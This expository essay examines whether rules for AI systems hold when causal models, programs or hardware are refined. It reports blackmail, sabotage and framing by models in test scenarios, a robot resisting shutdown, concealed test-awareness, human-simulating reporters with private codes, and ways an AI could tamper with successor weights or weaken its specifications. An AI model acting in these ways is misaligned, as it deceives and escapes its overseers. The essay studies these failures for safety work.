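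The party's own story uses a variable C for whether the opening is clear. The blast clears the opening (C = A), which lets them out (S = C), and it also kills the man (D = A). If we fix C at 1 and the party waits, they escape, the man lives, and the value is 10. Waiting is then better than blasting, so they intended to clear the opening. If we instead fix D at 1 and they wait, the man is dead, the opening is still blocked, and the value is −2, so they would still rather blast. Fixing both C and D would make waiting as good as blasting, but fixing C alone is enough, so by this definition the party did not intend his death.

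A different choice of variables changes the verdict. One can add a variable B for whether the man is blown to pieces, or use a single variable K for his being blown up and dying:

| Variables | Equations | Value of waiting with the variable fixed | Does the party intend his death? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening clear (C), death (D) | C = A, D = A, S = C | C fixed: 10; D fixed: −2 | No, only to clear the opening |
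| Blown to pieces (B), opening clear (C), death (D) | B = A, C = B, D = B, S = C | B fixed: 8; C fixed: 10; D fixed: −2 | No, but they intend to blow him to pieces |
| Blown up and killed (K), opening clear (C) | K = A, C = K, S = C | K fixed: 8; C fixed: 10 | Yes |

In the last row, K takes the place of D in the party's values. The act, the outcome and the values are the same in all three rows, and only the list of variables differs, which makes this a disputed mapping. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found the same dependence in a tram case where hitting one man stops the tram before it reaches five others. The person who diverts the tram intends only to hit the man if the model has separate variables for the hit and the death, but intends his death if one variable covers both. They suggest that the single variable is right for someone who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him.

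Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, correct some faults in this definition, such as its implication that agents can intend outcomes they don't believe they can influence. In their version, an agent that chooses one action over another intends to cause an outcome if the other action would have been just as good had it been guaranteed to cause that outcome too. This gives the same three verdicts for the cave.

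FitzPatrick's criterion could serve as a rule for choosing variables. Nobody can blow a man to pieces and keep him alive, so no intervention could set B to 1 and D to 0, and the modeller should merge the two variables. If the model must also include the means the party actually used, only the last row of the table remains.

Ward and colleagues judge an agent's intentions by the agent's own model, which represents its beliefs. An example they borrow from philosophy shows why. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis didn't intend that death, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. But this approach has an awkward consequence for very capable agents: the more finely an agent can separate a harm from the steps that lead to it, the fewer harms it intends by these definitions. For example, an agent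 that knew a great deal about blast injuries might represent the pressure wave, the damage to the lungs and the last heartbeat as separate variables, with death at the end of the chain. In that model, it intends only the pressure.

Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural test for whether an agent aims at an outcome, which doesn't require access to the agent's beliefs. An overseer guarantees the outcome by other means and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes. Suppose a robot sent to fetch coffee resists being switched off. If it stops resisting once nothing can switch it off, staying on was one of its aims. The test assumes that the agent adapts optimally to such changes, and the overseer still has to choose which outcomes to guarantee.

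### Indifference

An agent can do great harm without intending any. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would light the fire even if the car weren't going to burn, so he doesn't intend to destroy it. A system whose only aim is sales could leave a customer in debt in the same way. Foot compares merchants who sell cooking oil they know is poisonous with gravediggers who sell it to create work for themselves. Only the gravediggers intend the deaths, but Foot says that morality and law would treat both as murderers. So a rule against bad intentions isn't enough. The agent also has to care about the people it might harm, which is a matter of character.

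The closeness problem makes it hard to judge an agent, but it needn't stop a well-meaning agent from deciding what to do. The explorers need a narrow description of their aim because they have killed a man and want an excuse. If they cared enough about his death for it to count for −20 instead of −2, blasting would be worth 10 − 20 = −10. The party would then wait under every choice of variables in the table, and nobody would need to settle what they intended.

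This is a good reply, but it gives up part of what a constraint was for, because concern for the man can be outweighed. If more people were in the cave and their escape were worth 30, blasting would be worth 10 and the party would light the dynamite. The agent must also recognize a death when its model describes the event in other terms, and the diamond maximizer failed to do this with diamonds. A well-meaning agent would at least want to recognize deaths correctly, and might ask when unsure.

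### Training the right aim

One objection is that developers would have to produce an agent that cares about people, and they may not be able to tell whether they have. They can see what a model does, but a model that cares about people may behave just like one that has learned what the developers test for.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's attempts to train for more than correct behaviour. In fictional scenarios where a model could pursue its goal by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, did so in 22 per cent of cases on average. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant refusing very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained its refusal in terms of its ethics and values, the rate fell to about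 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with nearly three times as much data.

A very different set of examples, in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice, worked just as well. This set had 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 85 million in the largest set of refusals. The quality of the advice mattered. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19 per cent. In other experiments, blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent when they trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI systems. These gains persisted through later reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs.

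The advice result is the best evidence here for rules about aims. The model learned from advising other people and then behaved better itself, in situations its training didn't include. A list of forbidden acts would not obviously carry over to new situations in this way. The transcripts also suggest that the earlier misbehavior didn't come from a lack of vocabulary. Before this training, a model wrote that using a man's affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", called it an ethical grey area and did it anyway. Afterwards, a model considered the same threat and rejected it as coercion.

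Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like the tests and almost never blackmailed anyone in them, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. A model can therefore do well on a familiar test without having learned to behave well in other situations. The researchers also tried selecting training examples with the model that Anthropic then used to score responses, and this worked even less well than selecting for refusals. They think this model was poor at judging good behaviour in such situations, so a developer who wants to train the right aim first needs a scoring model that can recognize it. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out situations in which Claude would still take harmful action, and that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

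The model's good behaviour depended on how the scenario described the model. In one sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI system a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution also answered differently depending on whether researchers asked what Claude believed or asked "what do you think?", and the gap remained in Opus 4.5.

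## Do verdicts and proofs hold when detail is added?

In Foot's cave example, the explorers intend the man's death in one causal model but not in another, although they do the same thing in both. A rule of the form "never cause X" doesn't depend on intention, but adding variables to a model can also change the verdict on what caused X. Similarly, programmers can prove that a design obeys a rule, but the proof may not hold for the finished program, which has details that the design leaves out, or for the chip it runs on, which has more.

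### Two children and a bottle

Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have broken even if Suzy hadn't thrown. Most people say that Suzy's throw broke the bottle and Billy's didn't. But under the but-for test, which courts often use, an act is a cause of an injury only if the injury would not have happened without the act. By that standard, neither child broke the bottle.

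The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl devised a more elaborate test, which Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, apply to this story. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if it passes four steps:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. Hold some of the other variables at fixed values, which need not be their real ones. Undoing the event must now undo the outcome.
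3. Put the event back. The outcome must return, even if some of the fixed variables go back to behaving normally, and even if some of the remaining variables take the values they had in reality.
4. The event includes nothing unnecessary. If dropping a match caused a fire, "dropping a match and sneezing" doesn't count as a cause.

The simplest model of the story has three variables, each 1 for yes and 0 for no: Suzy throws (ST), Billy throws (BT) and the bottle shatters (BS).

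BS = max(ST, BT)

The test of Billy's throw holds ST at 0, so Suzy doesn't throw. The bottle then breaks if Billy throws and stays whole if he doesn't. It also breaks if both children throw, so Billy's throw passes every step and counts as a cause. Suzy's throw passes in the same way. The two throws have identical roles in the equation, so no test that uses only this model could tell them apart.

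Halpern and Hitchcock therefore add two variables, SH for "Suzy's rock hits the bottle" and BH for "Billy's rock hits the intact bottle":

SH = ST

BH = min(BT, 1 − SH)

BS = max(SH, BH)

With ST held at 0 again, Billy's throw still passes step 2 but fails step 3. In reality Billy's rock never hit an intact bottle, so BH was 0. If we set BH back to 0 while Billy throws and Suzy doesn't, nothing hits the bottle and it stays whole. No other choice of fixed variables makes Billy's throw a cause. Suzy's throw still passes. With BT held at 0, the bottle breaks if and only if she throws, and giving SH and BH their real values makes no difference.

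Billy breaks the rule "never cause a bottle to break" in the small model but not in the larger one. Here the extra detail improved the verdict. Halpern and Hitchcock conclude more generally that anyone who argues that one event was the cause and a rival event wasn't needs a variable that would have had a different value if the rival had been the cause. In a murder trial, that variable might be the side from which the bullet entered.

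In their account, the equations are objective once someone has chosen the variables, because people can in principle intervene and see what happens. The choice of variables is partly subjective. A traffic engineer may blame a car crash on the design of the road, while a psychologist may blame the driver's recent break-up, and a suitable model can support either answer.

### One lamp, two explanations

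More detail doesn't always settle a verdict. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (Halpern, 2018) discusses a lamp with three switches, each of which can point left, to the middle or right. The lamp is on whenever at least two switches point the same way. Suppose the first switch points right and the other two point left, so the lamp is on. The first switch's position seems irrelevant to the lamp being on.

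In a model with only the switches and the lamp, the first switch counts as a cause. If the second switch is held at right, the lamp is on when the first switch also points right and off when the first switch points to the middle. To get the expected verdict, Halpern adds three variables, which record whether two or more switches point left, to the middle or right. Only "two or more point left" was actually true. Step 3 lets us set "two or more point right" back to false, which turns the lamp off, so the first switch is not a cause.

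But the same lamp can also be described by its empty positions. With three switches and three positions, at least two switches share a position exactly when some position is empty. An engineer could therefore add variables for "no switch points left", "no switch points to the middle" and "no switch points right", and in that model the first switch is a cause. The middle position is empty in reality and stays empty in the imagined case where the second switch points right, so step 3 changes nothing.

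Both larger models agree with the small one about every setting of the switches, yet they give opposite verdicts. Halpern's answer is that they represent different stories. A modeller who adds a variable accepts that it makes sense to intervene on it, and a lamp with a detector for matching switches could break in different ways from a lamp with a detector for empty positions. If the lamp contains one of these detectors, its wiring determines which model applies. Halpern also allows variables that match no physical part and only help a person structure the story. With such variables, the lamp is a case of disputed mapping.

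### A verdict that never settles

Halpern and Hitchcock asked whether a verdict could keep changing as a model gains variables. They pointed out that a lawyer could reasonably attack a model if adding one more variable would reverse its conclusion. Halpern later showed that the reversals can continue forever.

Halpern first limits what a modeller may add. Without a limit, anyone could make Billy's throw count as a cause of the bottle breaking by inventing a new route from the throw to the bottle. Halpern therefore requires the old variables to respond to every intervention on one another just as they did before. He calls a larger model that meets this requirement a conservative extension. It is a refinement of the smaller model because it adds detail without contradicting anything in it.

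Now take two unrelated events, A and B, which both happened. The background conditions make B equal to 1 whatever A is, so A is not a cause of B. Halpern then adds one variable at a time:

| Model | New variable | B is 0 only if | Is A a cause of B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| M₀ | none | never | No |
| M₁ | X₁, which is normally 1 | A = 0 and X₁ = 0 | Yes |
| M₂ | Y₁, which copies X₁ | A = 0 and X₁ = Y₁ = 0, or A = 1 and X₁ ≠ Y₁ | No |
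| M₃ | X₂, which is normally 1 | as in M₂, or A = 0 and X₂ = 0 | Yes |

In M₁, X₁ stays at 1 unless somebody interferes with it, so B is 1 whatever A is, as in M₀. But the test allows us to hold X₁ at 0. B then happens exactly when A does, so A counts as a cause.

In M₂, Y₁ always equals X₁ unless somebody intervenes, so M₂ contradicts nothing in M₁. B now depends on A only when X₁ and Y₁ are both 0. When we restore A, step 3 lets us return just one of them to its actual value of 1. The two variables then differ, so B becomes 0 and A fails the test. Adding X₂ makes A a cause again, as adding X₁ did. Adding a copy of X₂ undoes this, and the pattern continues without end.

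The construction works for any two independent events. If A is an agent's act and B is a harm, a prosecutor can always refine the model so that A caused B, and the defence can always refine it further so that A didn't cause B. Neither side has to deny any causal relation in the original model.

### Halpern's reply

Halpern calls this result disconcerting but doesn't think it matters much in practice. A child may believe that throwing a rock is enough to break a bottle, and later learn that the rock has to hit it. Most of what the child hasn't noticed will be irrelevant, except in very unusual circumstances. The variables in the construction matter only when X₁ or X₂ has an abnormal value.

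A story about an assassin shows how to build this idea into the test. The assassin decides not to poison the victim's coffee, but a bodyguard has put an antidote in it, and the victim drinks it and lives. The victim survives if the assassin holds back or the antidote is there, so the equation has the same form as the three-variable model of the bottle. The antidote therefore counts as a cause of survival. Most people disagree, because there was no poison for it to counteract. M₁ has the same form, with A in the place of the antidote and X₁ in the place of the assassin's restraint.

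The extended test ranks possible states of the world by how normal they are. Step 2 can now use an imagined state only if it is at least as normal as what really happened. Poisoning someone's coffee is abnormal, so imagining it cannot make the antidote count as a cause.

Halpern then requires that a state in which a new variable departs from its equation not count as being as normal as the real state. He proves that, under this condition, a single event that was not a cause cannot become one, however many variables the modeller adds. If such an event did become a cause in the larger model, some imagined state would have to pass the test. If the new variables follow their equations in that state, they add nothing, and the same state would have passed in the smaller model. If any of them departs from its equation, the state is too abnormal to use. A therefore never becomes a cause in the construction.

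Combinations of events are less stable. In another of Halpern's examples, two scanners record a ballot, and the candidate wins if the ballot shows a vote, if the first scanner records one, or if both scanners do. The first scanner's record alone is a cause of the win, so by step 4 the two records together are not. After Halpern adds a variable for a vote that the first scanner records but the ballot doesn't show, the first record alone is no longer a cause, but the two records together are. After he adds another variable, for votes that both scanners record but the ballot doesn't show, the two together stop being a cause as well. But under the normality condition, a combination that has stopped being a cause can't become one again.

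Halpern admits that the condition is strong. It treats whatever the new variables really did as normal, and excludes imagined cases in which they did something else. Such cases are not always abnormal. To show that Suzy's throw was a cause, for example, we imagine that neither child threw a rock, although both did, and nobody finds it abnormal when two children don't throw rocks. Halpern thinks the condition is often reasonable, since people tend not to mention things that are as they expect. It is less reasonable when an agent is looking for unusual circumstances, because the agent may have found a way to change a variable that the modeller left out.

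### How detail can excuse an act

Even with Halpern's condition, a simple model's verdict that an agent's act was a cause may be reversed when detail is added, as it was for Billy. Only the verdict that an act was not a cause is sure to hold. For someone who wants to enforce "never cause X", it would be better if the verdicts of causation were the stable ones.

It was right to clear Billy of breaking the bottle, but suppose two chatbots each send the same customer a false deadline. She reads one message, panics and buys, then sees the other a minute later. In a model with variables only for the two messages and the purchase, both messages are causes. If the model also records which message she read first, the later one is not a cause. Under this more detailed model, the second chatbot has not broken the rule "never cause a purchase by deception", even though it did exactly what the first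 one did and would have succeeded if the first had been slower.

The rule's author could forbid the false message itself, whether or not it has any effect. This covers the second chatbot, but a list of forbidden acts brings back the problem of acts that the list omits. Forbidding the attempt would also cover it, but the author would then have to say what an agent intends.

The author could instead fix the variables before anyone acts. Halpern mentions a method for finding the causes of software errors in which the program's specification determines the variables. An agent accused of causing harm could not then escape blame by adding a convenient detail afterwards. But the author would have to include the details that matter, such as whose rock hit the bottle, and somebody would need authority to add any the author missed.

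### Correct programs that leak secrets

Computer scientists have studied refinement for decades because it is a way to build programs. A programmer starts with a specification and replaces it, step by step, with more detailed versions until a computer can run one. A specification often leaves choices open, and each step may settle some of them. The implementation is a refinement of the specification if it can do only what the specification permits.

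Whether a rule still holds after refinement depends on the kind of rule. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes a system by the set of its possible runs, where a run is the sequence of states the system goes through. Some rules, such as "never write to the network after reading a file", can be checked on each run separately. Refinement cannot break such a rule. If every run that the specification permits obeys it, so does every run of the implementation, because refinement can only remove runs.

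Adding detail can break a rule that compares runs. Clarkson and Schneider mention limits on a system's average response time over all its runs. Suppose the average must not exceed one second, and the specification permits responses in 0.5 or 1.3 seconds. A system that uses both equally often averages 0.9 seconds and meets the limit. An implementation that always takes 1.3 seconds also follows the specification, but it exceeds the limit.

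Secrecy is a more serious case. Morgan, in *The Shadow Knows*, considers programs with a visible variable v and a hidden variable h. Let each be a single bit. The specification is "set v to 0 or 1", and it permits four combinations:

| Secret bit h | Output v | Permitted by the specification? | Possible if v copies h? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | No |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | No |
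| 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

Someone who sees the output and knows only the specification learns nothing about the secret, since either output is possible with either secret. Suppose a programmer implements the specification with the command "set v to h", which copies the secret into the output. The output is always 0 or 1, as the specification requires, so this is a correct refinement. But anyone who knows the program can read the secret from the output. Computer scientists call this the Refinement Paradox.

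An inspector who checked the runs one by one would find no fault with any of them, because the leak lies in the absence of runs in which the output differs from the secret.

Morgan tracks what an observer can work out by adding a third variable, the "shadow", which holds every value the secret could still have. After "set v to 0 or 1" the shadow is {0, 1}, and after "set v to h" it contains only the true value. Morgan then defines a stricter kind of refinement that must not reduce the observer's ignorance, which rules out the copying program.

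The shadow also shows that whether a program keeps a secret can depend on how finely it is divided into steps, even when its possible results stay the same. Suppose a program chooses v from the set {h, 1 − h} in a single step. The observer sees v but can't tell whether it is h or 1 − h. If the program instead chooses between two separate commands, "set v to h" and "set v to 1 − h", v can take the same values as before. But Morgan assumes that an observer can see which command ran, so the observer can work out h from v.

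The problem also occurs in practical software. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) examines a published design for a stack (a store from which programs take the newest item first) that several programs can use at the same time. The paper shows that the design correctly refines an ideal stack, in which each operation happens all at once, but that a program that keeps a secret when it uses the ideal stack can leak it when it uses the real one.

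One of the two main ways to prevent this is to choose a rule that refinement can't break. For example, the rule might require that any two runs that look the same to a member of the public at the start must keep looking the same to that person. If this holds for every pair of runs, it also holds for every pair that remains after refinement removes some runs. Clarkson and Schneider show that a class of rules, which they call safety hyperproperties, survives refinement. However, such a rule can forbid harmless designs. The example rule excludes "set v to 0 or 1" before any refinement, because two runs that begin alike may end with different outputs.

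The other way, which Morgan took, is to define refinement more strictly. *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) does the same for systems that run several processes at once. It uses two conditions that together guarantee that secret activity has no effect on what the public sees. An implementation counts as a security-preserving refinement only if it meets each condition whenever the specification does. This definition ensures that secrecy is preserved, but someone still has to prove that the implementation satisfies it.

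### Which kind of rule is "never manipulate"?

The answer depends on exactly what the rule forbids. "Never tell a customer that an offer ends before it really does" can be checked one conversation at a time, given the facts about the offer. "Never use a customer's fear to decide what to sell her" requires comparing conversations, because it depends on what the chatbot would have told her if she had been calm.

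Suppose a shop's specification lets its chatbot begin with either the cheap coat or the expensive one, and the finished chatbot begins with the expensive coat whenever a customer sounds anxious. The specification permits each conversation, so a reviewer who reads the transcripts one at a time will find nothing wrong. But the customer's anxiety corresponds to the secret bit, and the choice of coat copies it.

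Rules about causes also compare runs. The Halpern-Pearl test compares what happened with hypothetical cases in which the supposed cause didn't happen. *Concurrent Hyperproperties* (2023) lists causality, information flow and robustness among the things that rules about sets of runs can express. Ward and colleagues' behavioural test for an agent's aims similarly compares what the agent does with and without a guarantee of the outcome.

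Refinement therefore seems able to break much of what people mean by "never manipulate". A proof that a chatbot's design is free of manipulation in this sense would not automatically cover the chatbot a company builds from that design. The company would have to compare conversations directly, for example by giving the finished chatbot the same request in a calm voice and an anxious one.

### Networks proved robust in the wrong arithmetic

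The copying program stayed within its specification, but real machines often do things that a proof's model excludes. When they do, even a rule that applies to each run separately can fail.

Proofs about neural networks are a well-studied example. A classifier is robust at an image if it gives the same answer for every image within some small distance of it. Several programs can prove this for particular networks and images. Most of them assume the network computes with exact numbers, but computers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers to a limited number of digits.

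Rounding makes results depend on the order of the steps. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100, and adding 0.4 again leaves 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Different chips and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so two computers can run the same network and get slightly different results.

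*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that these differences can defeat a proof. Jia and Rinard used two networks, one for handwritten digits and one for small photographs, with 32 images each, and ran each network with five standard implementations of the same calculation. A verifier had declared the network robust in all 320 resulting cases, but in 82 of them Jia and Rinard found an image within the permitted distance that the network classified differently. The number ranged from 8 to 32 out of 64, depending on the implementation. Jia and Rinard had adjusted the original images to lie at the very edge of what the verifier would accept, so they were not typical.

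One might hope that a more cautious verifier would leave enough room for rounding. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this with a certifier that is deliberately conservative, does its own calculations exactly and comes with a formal proof of correctness. It looks at the network's lead, meaning how far the score of the winning answer exceeds that of a rival. It also uses a number L, which limits how much the lead can change per unit of distance between images. The certifier declares an image robust at distance ε if

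lead > L × ε

for every rival answer. With a lead of 5, an L of 10 and an ε of 0.3, for example, the lead could shrink by at most 3 and the image would pass.

For three ordinary networks, Murray found certificates that rounding made false, but only at distances of about two millionths or less. A search of the test images found none at the distances people use, between 0.141 and 0.3, so the exact proof was good enough in practice for these networks.

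The result was different for deliberately altered networks. Murray changed the weights of the digit network so that the change made almost no difference in exact arithmetic but greatly increased the effect of rounding. The altered network still classified 98.33 per cent of test images correctly, compared with 98.40 per cent before. The certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images as robust, and Murray found counterexamples for 24 of them. For altered versions of two other networks, there were counterexamples for 204 and 370 images, or 2.5 and 7.9 per cent of those certified. The true numbers may be higher, since the search could have missed some.

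These percentages are small, but the certifier could not distinguish an altered network from an ordinary one, because the two are nearly identical in the arithmetic it uses. The certificates for the ordinary networks were valid only because the rounding errors happened to be tiny, and the certifier never checked those errors. Someone who controls the weights can make the errors large enough to invalidate a certificate, and an AI system that trains its successor would have that control.

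The problem affects more than one tool. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved that a verifier can be right about the exact network but wrong about the deployed one. Every verifier they tested failed in some cases.

Murray also offers a repaired check, which requires the lead to exceed L × ε by a further amount, large enough to cover the rounding errors at every image within the distance. It takes milliseconds per image and rejects all the certificates that Murray had refuted, while rejecting few valid ones on most of the networks. The mathematics has a machine-checked proof, but that proof assumes standard rules for rounding, and the certifier that people can run is a separate Python program that nobody has formally verified.

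### Memory that changes when a program reads it

Programmers also rely on assumptions about hardware. Most computers keep their working data in chips with rows of cells, each storing one bit as an electric charge. In almost every model of a computer, reading from memory changes nothing, and a program can alter a piece of data only by writing to it.

In 2014, researchers showed that in many ordinary memory chips, reading one row very frequently could disturb the charge in the rows beside it and flip some of their bits, even though no program had written to those rows. Security researchers call the fault Rowhammer. Manufacturers have since added defences, and researchers have found ways around several of them.

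A rule might forbid an AI system from ever writing to the memory that holds its successor's weights. A proof that the system's program contains no such write could be correct, and the weights could still change. At the level of the program, the system only reads its own data, but those reads can disturb the electric charge in neighbouring memory cells that hold the weights. This is an uncovered act, and studying the program more closely would not reveal it.

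The fault became a serious problem as manufacturers packed memory cells more closely together. An assumption that holds for one generation of chips can therefore fail for the next, even if the program and its proof stay the same. A company that relies on such a proof has to recheck the assumption whenever it buys new hardware.

### When AI writes the program and the proof

AI systems can now write both a program and the proof that it is correct, so people may soon read neither. Hickey (2026) proposes in *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* that engineers review only the specification. In Hickey's example, an engineer would read 25 lines of specification instead of 5,000 lines of code, while a small, trusted program checks the proof. Murray's work on rounding already followed a similar pattern. AI tools helped develop the proofs, and Murray audited the definitions, assumptions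 and statements of the main theorems.

The extra cost seems manageable. In a test with five software components, asking an AI agent to specify and verify its own code always cost more than usual, but less than three times as much, and less than 1.4 times as much for the three cheapest components.

The main risk then lies in the specification. Hickey worries that an agent might weaken it to make the proof easy, and suggests several automatic checks. One is to confirm that at least one input satisfies the specification's conditions, because a specification that applies to no input is trivially true. Another is to plant errors in the program and confirm that the proof fails. A third is to have an independent agent write test cases from the original plain-language request and prove that the specification implies them.

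These checks catch careless or empty specifications. But a specification that defines the acceptable outputs for each input still applies to one run at a time. If it allows more than one output, as "set v to 0 or 1" does, a program can satisfy it and leak a secret by copying a secret bit into v. Planting errors won't expose the leak, because the specification allows either value. Someone has to think of secrecy and write it down as a rule about several runs.

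Hickey's design also depends on the layers below the program. It needs a verified translator from the program to machine code and a formal model of what each processor instruction does. Hickey cites one such model, which its developers compared with an older model and, where that wasn't possible, with real processors. These comparisons are good evidence that the instructions do what the model predicts, but they would not reveal a fault like Rowhammer, in which every instruction returns the right result while data is corrupted in a row of memory the program never used.

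## Can anyone check the mapping between levels?

Chip designers know which amount of charge stands for a 1 because they chose it, but training determines what a neural network's activations represent. Activations are the numbers that the network's parts pass to one another as it processes an input. To enforce the rule "never use a customer's fear to decide what to sell her" by inspecting a chatbot's activations, an overseer would have to find a mapping from those numbers to ideas such as fear, and then check whether it is correct.

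### Two reporters that pass the same training

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center. They imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning program that searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good. In their main example, the system guards a diamond in a vault. Keeping the diamond safe produces good footage, but so does letting a thief take it and putting a picture of it in front of the camera. The model may well represent the picture, since the picture explains what the camera will show, but a person who sees only the footage can't tell that the diamond is gone.

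The developers could train another model, the reporter, to read the predictor's activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" They would train it on cases where people are confident of the answer. This might produce a *direct translator*, which reports what the predictor represents, or a *human simulator*, which works out what a person watching the footage would say.

| What happened | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label a person writes |
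|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in the vault, camera working | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond stolen, camera shows an empty stand | No | No | No |
| Diamond stolen, picture in front of the camera | No | Yes | Yes |

The reporters differ only in the last row. Adding such cases to the training data would make training favour the simulator, because the person who writes the labels would believe the misleading picture. Without such cases, training favours neither reporter. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* compares the outcome to a coin flip.

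A reporter for the chatbot has the same problem. It may detect whatever would make a reviewer write "frightened" on the transcript, and only appear to detect the customer's fear.

### Fixes and counterexamples

Christiano and his co-authors rejected a training method if anyone could describe a plausible case in which it would still produce the human simulator.

One proposal was to penalize complicated or slow reporters, in the hope that reading off an answer is easier than simulating a person. But if the predictor's model of the world differs greatly from ours, translating it may take more work than guessing what a person would say. Another proposal was to require that the reporter's answers help a second AI system with its own task. But the two systems could develop a private code in which the wording of a false answer carries the useful information.

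Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reports on the centre's competition for new ideas, discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. Suppose the footage is blurred on 100 evenings, and the diamond is missing on ten of them. A person would think it was probably there every time, so a simple human simulator answers "yes" 100 times, while the direct translator answers "no" on the right ten evenings. A reward for variety rules out the simulator that always answers "yes". But a simulator can use the predictor's activations as a source of random numbers and answer "no" on ten evenings chosen by chance. Its answers then vary as much as the direct translator's, but on average only one of its ten "no" answers is correct.

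These counterexamples show that a method could fail, but not that it usually would. This limitation matters less for a constraint, which is supposed to hold in unusual cases too.

### Turning activations into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a method that resembles the proposal to make the reporter useful to another AI. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a short text, and a second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so nobody has to supply correct answers about what the activation contains.

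In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The verbalizer's text for the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the text, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference between the results to Claude's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, so the text had some causal connection to what Claude was about to write.

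The verbalizer's texts also indicated that Claude sometimes suspected it was being tested but didn't write that. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not confirm this directly, because nobody can observe a model's beliefs. They instead checked that such texts were more common for test transcripts than for real conversations, and less common when they made the tests more realistic. A verbalizer that only guessed from how the transcript looked might also pass this check, much as a human simulator would.

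The texts often contain false details, such as the name of a king whom the input never mentions. To test how much this matters to the training, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* trained a verbalizer and reconstructor on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, starting from deliberately false descriptions. By the end, 99.3 per cent of the verbalizer's claims were still implausible, yet the reconstructor recovered 68 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 70 per cent for a pair that started normally. Even in the normal pair, the share of plausible claims fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent during the reward-based stage of training.

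One possible reason is that the texts usually quote the input's last word correctly, which may be enough for a good reconstruction. Another is that the false statements follow a pattern that the reconstructor learns to read, which would be the private code from the counterexample. Anthropic's larger version did better. About 64 per cent of its claims about a passage's theme were plausible, but only 24 per cent of those about details were. A rule about manipulation often depends on a detail, such as whether the discount really ends at midnight.

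### Any network, any algorithm

Many researchers trust an intervention like the one with the mouse more than a reading of activations alone. If someone changes the activations that supposedly hold a concept, and the output changes in the way the concept implies, the mapping seems to have found something real. This is the test for a faithful abstraction, with a network at the lower level and an algorithm at the higher one. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that almost any network can pass this test if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated.

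One of their tasks is to complete sentences such as "Ana and Ben found a coin. Ben gave it to", where the right answer is "Ana". Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or the person named second. It then outputs the other name. To see whether a network works this way, they use interchange interventions:

1. Take another sentence, such as "Carl and Dora baked a cake. Carl gave it to". Here the giver is the person named first.
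2. In the algorithm, copy that value into the run on Ana and Ben. The algorithm now treats Ana as the giver and answers "Ben".
3. Run the network on both sentences. At some layer, use an alignment map, a reversible function, to convert each set of activations into new variables, some of which are supposed to hold the algorithm's variable. Copy those from the run on Carl and Dora into the run on Ana and Ben, convert back, and let the network finish.
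4. Count a match if the network also answers "Ben".

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of trials that match. A score of 100 per cent is supposed to mean that the network carries out the algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues proved that, under five assumptions, some alignment map always gives a perfect score. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Each layer must keep all the information about the input, and for each possible output, some setting of the layer must lead to it. The network must be large enough to hold the algorithm's steps in order. The network must also solve the task, so the proof covers only algorithms that give the right answers. For common language models, the assumption about keeping information almost certainly holds before training, if one ignores rounding.

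Their experiments dropped the assumption that the network solves the task. They used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learn to complete the sentences. Yet with a flexible alignment map, itself a small neural network, models of every size scored 100 per cent with random weights, before any training. The smallest models scored lower after training.

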